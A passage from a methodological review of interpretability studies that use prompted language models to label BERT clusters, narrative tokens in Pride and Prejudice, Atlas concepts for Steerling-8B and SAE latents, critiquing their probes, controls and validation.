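(ChatGPT's figures add up to only 93%.) ChatGPT gave no syntactic labels, but its labels and people's differ on far more clusters when it comes to word form. ChatGPT tended to find a shared topic even when people saw only a shared form. It labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", and a cluster of hyphenated words "Accomplishments and Awards". A researcher who relied on these labels would conclude that BERT groups words by topic where it may be grouping them by grammar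 or spelling.

Some of these mistakes came from the input, a list of words that didn't show where each word appeared in its sentence. Human annotators had found several clusters of words that begin sentences, but ChatGPT labelled one of these clusters "Sports Terminology". It also labelled a cluster of cricket scores as numerical data until it was given ten example sentences.

Other mistakes came from the instructions. When Mousi and colleagues asked for a string of letters that the words shared, ChatGPT corrected all of its errors on clusters based on word form. A prompt that asked for a shared part-of-speech tag from the Penn Treebank also worked on the example they show. But these prompts only help if the researcher knows which kind of relationship to ask about. One solution would be to run all three prompts on every cluster and test each answer on new text.

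Ten of the 58 clusters whose human labels were better had no ChatGPT label, because a content filter had blocked the request. One of these clusters contained words about crime and assault. The filters also prevented the team from labelling racial slurs in a model trained to detect hate speech. Such gaps are a particular problem for research on bias, because the missing labels are concentrated in the topic under study.

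### Clusters that people could not interpret

ChatGPT labelled 21 of the 26 clusters that human annotators had marked as uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to its ability to process large amounts of text. Some of the labels look like real insights, such as "US State Abbreviations", which anyone can check against a list but an annotator from another country might easily miss.

ChatGPT may also have read too much into some clusters. The default prompt was to label the words, with no option to answer that they had nothing in common. ChatGPT gave the cluster of verbs a plausible topic where none existed, and GPT-4 did something similar with the invented constructions in Dunn and Eida's experiment. Mousi and colleagues don't report separate ratings for the 21 labels, so the number that raters accepted is unknown.

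Two tests could settle the question. One would give ChatGPT lists of random words and count how often it returns a confident label. The other would mix each cluster's words with others from the same text and ask a separate labeller to pick out the members using only the label. "US State Abbreviations" would probably pass this second test easily, while "Actions/Events in News Articles" would also fit many verbs outside the cluster.

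### Probes that do not depend on the name

Mousi and colleagues then trained probes on the model's vectors, each to separate the words of one cluster from other words. On 17 BERT clusters with names such as "Spanish male names" and "Locations in New York City", accuracy was between 94% and 100%. The team presents this as evidence that BERT has learned these concepts.

As in Dunn and Eida's experiment with Pythia, however, high accuracy was likely from the start, because the clusters came from the same vectors that the probe received. Renaming a cluster from "Spanish male names" to "fruit" would not change the probe's accuracy on it, so a better labeller would change what the researchers say about BERT without changing any of their measurements.

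The same problem affects their comparison of different models on these 17 clusters. Probes on BERT averaged about 97% and those on XLNet, another language model, about 92%. XLNet may represent the concepts less clearly, or it may just group words differently from BERT, whose clusters served as the labels.

A hypothesis function would avoid this circularity. A labeller could mark Spanish male names in new text without using BERT's clusters, and the probe would then have to predict those marks. ChatGPT described each cluster, but nobody tested the descriptions as hypotheses.

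The team's analysis of individual neurons has a similar limit. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on a cluster's words than on a random set. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, they found 17 clusters of adverbs, including separate ones for adverbs of time and adverbs of degree, whereas the Penn Treebank has only four adverb tags. On average, 36% of the top ten neurons for an adverb cluster were also among the top ten for adverbs as a whole. Chance would give about 1%, but some overlap was inevitable because each cluster is part of the larger category. The cluster names were also not always so detailed, and ten of the 13 noun clusters were labelled simply "Nouns".

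### A novel labelled by ChatGPT and checked by people

People can correct a prompted model's labels before using them. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT label every token in the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others". They refined the category definitions over several rounds, then reviewed all 5,088 tokens in context and discussed the doubtful ones. They don't report how many labels they changed, so the study gives no measure of ChatGPT's accuracy.

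A linear probe on BERT's vectors classified 94% of the test tokens correctly, and the same probe on random vectors classified 47% correctly. Bei and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes narrative information. This control is too easy to beat, because about 70% of the tokens are "others" and always giving that answer would score about 70%. The random-vector probe did worse because its training gave extra weight to rare categories.

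The control also gave every token its own random vector, so two occurrences of "he" had unrelated vectors. A list of words that marks "he" and "Elizabeth" as characters would outperform this control without using any information about the narrative. Bondielli and colleagues' control, which assigns a random tag to each distinct word, would have been more informative.

Grammar is another possible explanation. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character tokens, and prepositions and similar words make up 43.1% of the space tokens. Bei and colleagues point out that their definitions created part of this link. A different labeller using the same definitions would have the same problem. They also note that they haven't tested a classifier that uses only parts of speech, which would show how much of the 94% comes from grammar alone.

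However, individual labels matter a great deal for causality, the rarest category. It has only 25 tokens, eight of them in the test set. The probe found six of those eight, so changing a single label could move its recall by more than ten percentage points. Some of the labels are doubtful even after the review. Eleven of the 25 tokens are the word "for", including the one in "what an establishment it would be for one of them", but the "for" in "What a fine thing for our girls" is labelled "others".

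The team also found inconsistent boundaries, with "into the neighbourhood" labelled as a single unit in one place and word by word in another. Checking every label removes many mistakes, but people correcting existing labels may leave such inconsistencies unless they compare similar cases.

### One annotator for 1.5 trillion tokens

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built an annotation system called Atlas to label about 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts, producing more labels than any team could check. They used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model that routes its predictions through named concepts. Researchers can therefore see which concepts contributed to an output and increase or reduce their influence.

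Atlas is a large example of distillation, and it has three stages:

1. Mistral Small 24B, a prompted model, wrote free-form tags for 44 million short passages. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters. The team removed incoherent clusters, had the same model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. The team trained a much smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled passages, then ran it on the full corpus of about 11 billion passages.

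A language model also did most of the checking. It rated each label's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5, and the team counted a rating of 2 or more as a success. By this standard, 97.5% of the original tags and 98% of the concepts derived from them succeeded. The standard is low, since a rating of 2 means that the concept is only minimally present. Human ratings of 50 passages at each of these two stages were about 0.4 points higher than the model's.

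The small annotator, which labelled the full corpus, did less well. Its concepts had an average rating of 2.94 on new passages, compared with 3.50 for those in the second stage. Only the language model rated the small annotator's concepts.

A larger study tested the concept names by showing human participants the words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. Nine people first wrote their own names for 100 concepts and rated how well the words fitted together. They recognised a concept in 55% of cases and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

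Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants and between 2.1 and 2.7 for names taken from similar concepts. This is a stronger test than the one Mousi and colleagues used, because some participants had to name concepts themselves before anyone judged the model's names. Madsen and colleagues likewise warn that people may call a label reasonable without checking whether they would have chosen it.

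The study supports the names, but it doesn't show that Atlas attaches them to the right passages. The ratings cover only the concepts Atlas assigned, so they give little information about the ones it missed. Madsen and colleagues treat a missing label as unknown rather than as a zero, and they designed the annotator's training accordingly. A researcher who used Atlas to test a neuron would also need to know reliably which passages lack a concept.

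Atlas also labels whole passages, typically 150 tokens or more. If a 150-token passage about Pokémon contains ten tokens that refer to Pokémon, copying the passage's label to every token gives a precision of 7%. Steerling-8B has to learn which tokens a concept applies to. During training, a concept counts as present in a passage if it is active on any token.

Steerling-8B was trained on its annotator's labels, so a different annotator would have produced a different model. The choice of annotator might also affect the study's most striking result, that models trained this way become more interpretable as they get larger. One sign of this was that larger models predicted concepts more accurately. They may understand the concepts better, or they may just be better at imitating the annotator's mistakes. Gold labels for a few hundred passages would help to distinguish these explanations.

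### Descriptions that code can partly check

Some categories need a model's judgement for only part of the decision. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a structured language for describing SAE latents. It is modelled on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, and it has three basic elements:

| Element | Matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
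| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

A description can combine these elements. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a latent that responds to times followed by "p.m.". A description can also require a context, such as politics.

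GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and also scored the descriptions. The scoring was partly independent of the model, because most of the scores depended on whether the description matched text that actually activated the latent. However, such text was far more common in the test than in ordinary text, so an overly broad description could still score well.

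On GPT-2, the best method using ordinary English scored slightly higher than the structured descriptions on all six measures, including 0.86 compared with 0.81 for recognising activating text. Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that the structured descriptions are as accurate as ordinary English is therefore a little generous. The structured descriptions have a clearer advantage in consistency. When GPT-4o-mini saw different examples for the same latent, it wrote an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used ordinary English.

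Precise descriptions would also help a labeller, which would use them as instructions. In a test with 24 AI experts, one English description referred to "hours in the 'p.m.' format", which one participant took to mean any time in the evening. Everyone who saw the structured version included "p.m." in their examples. For nine of the 12 latents tested, participants using structured descriptions were better at writing phrases that did and didn't activate the latent.

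In the study, GPT-4o-mini judged whether text matched a description, even when the description was an exact string. A researcher could instead use code to find every "p.m." without error, then prompt a model to judge only the words before it. If a million tokens contain 100 instances of "p.m.", the model can make at most 100 false positives, whereas a model that judged every token with a 2% false positive rate would make about 20,000.

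This works less well for more abstract latents. Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions of later layers are longer and use more fields, and they conclude that latents become more complex deeper in the model. A different labelling model might distinguish words from categories differently, so the analysis is worth repeating with a second one. If the trend holds, researchers will depend most on a prompted model's judgement for later layers.

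### Running one analysis with both kinds of label

The most direct way to measure a labeller's effect is to repeat an analysis with different labels and keep everything else the same. Bondielli et al., Mousi et al. and Bei et al. each used only one set of labels, so we can only infer from their methods how another labeller would have changed their results.

Bei and colleagues could make the comparison most easily, provided they kept ChatGPT's original labels. They could train one probe on the original labels and another on the corrected labels, then test both against the corrected labels. The result would also be relevant to probes for people's names, because their "character" category is close to an entity category, although it includes pronouns.

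Repeating Bondielli and colleagues' analysis would be more informative because GUM already has gold tags. Tagging about 250,000 tokens with a prompted model would use roughly 6 to 13 million tokens at the rate used above. Researchers could then compare the size of each group of latents and the overlap between groups under the two sets of tags. Large differences for nouns or verbs would be a serious warning, but differences only in interjections and the tag X would be much less surprising. The comparison should also include some newly annotated text, in case GUM was in the labeller's training data.
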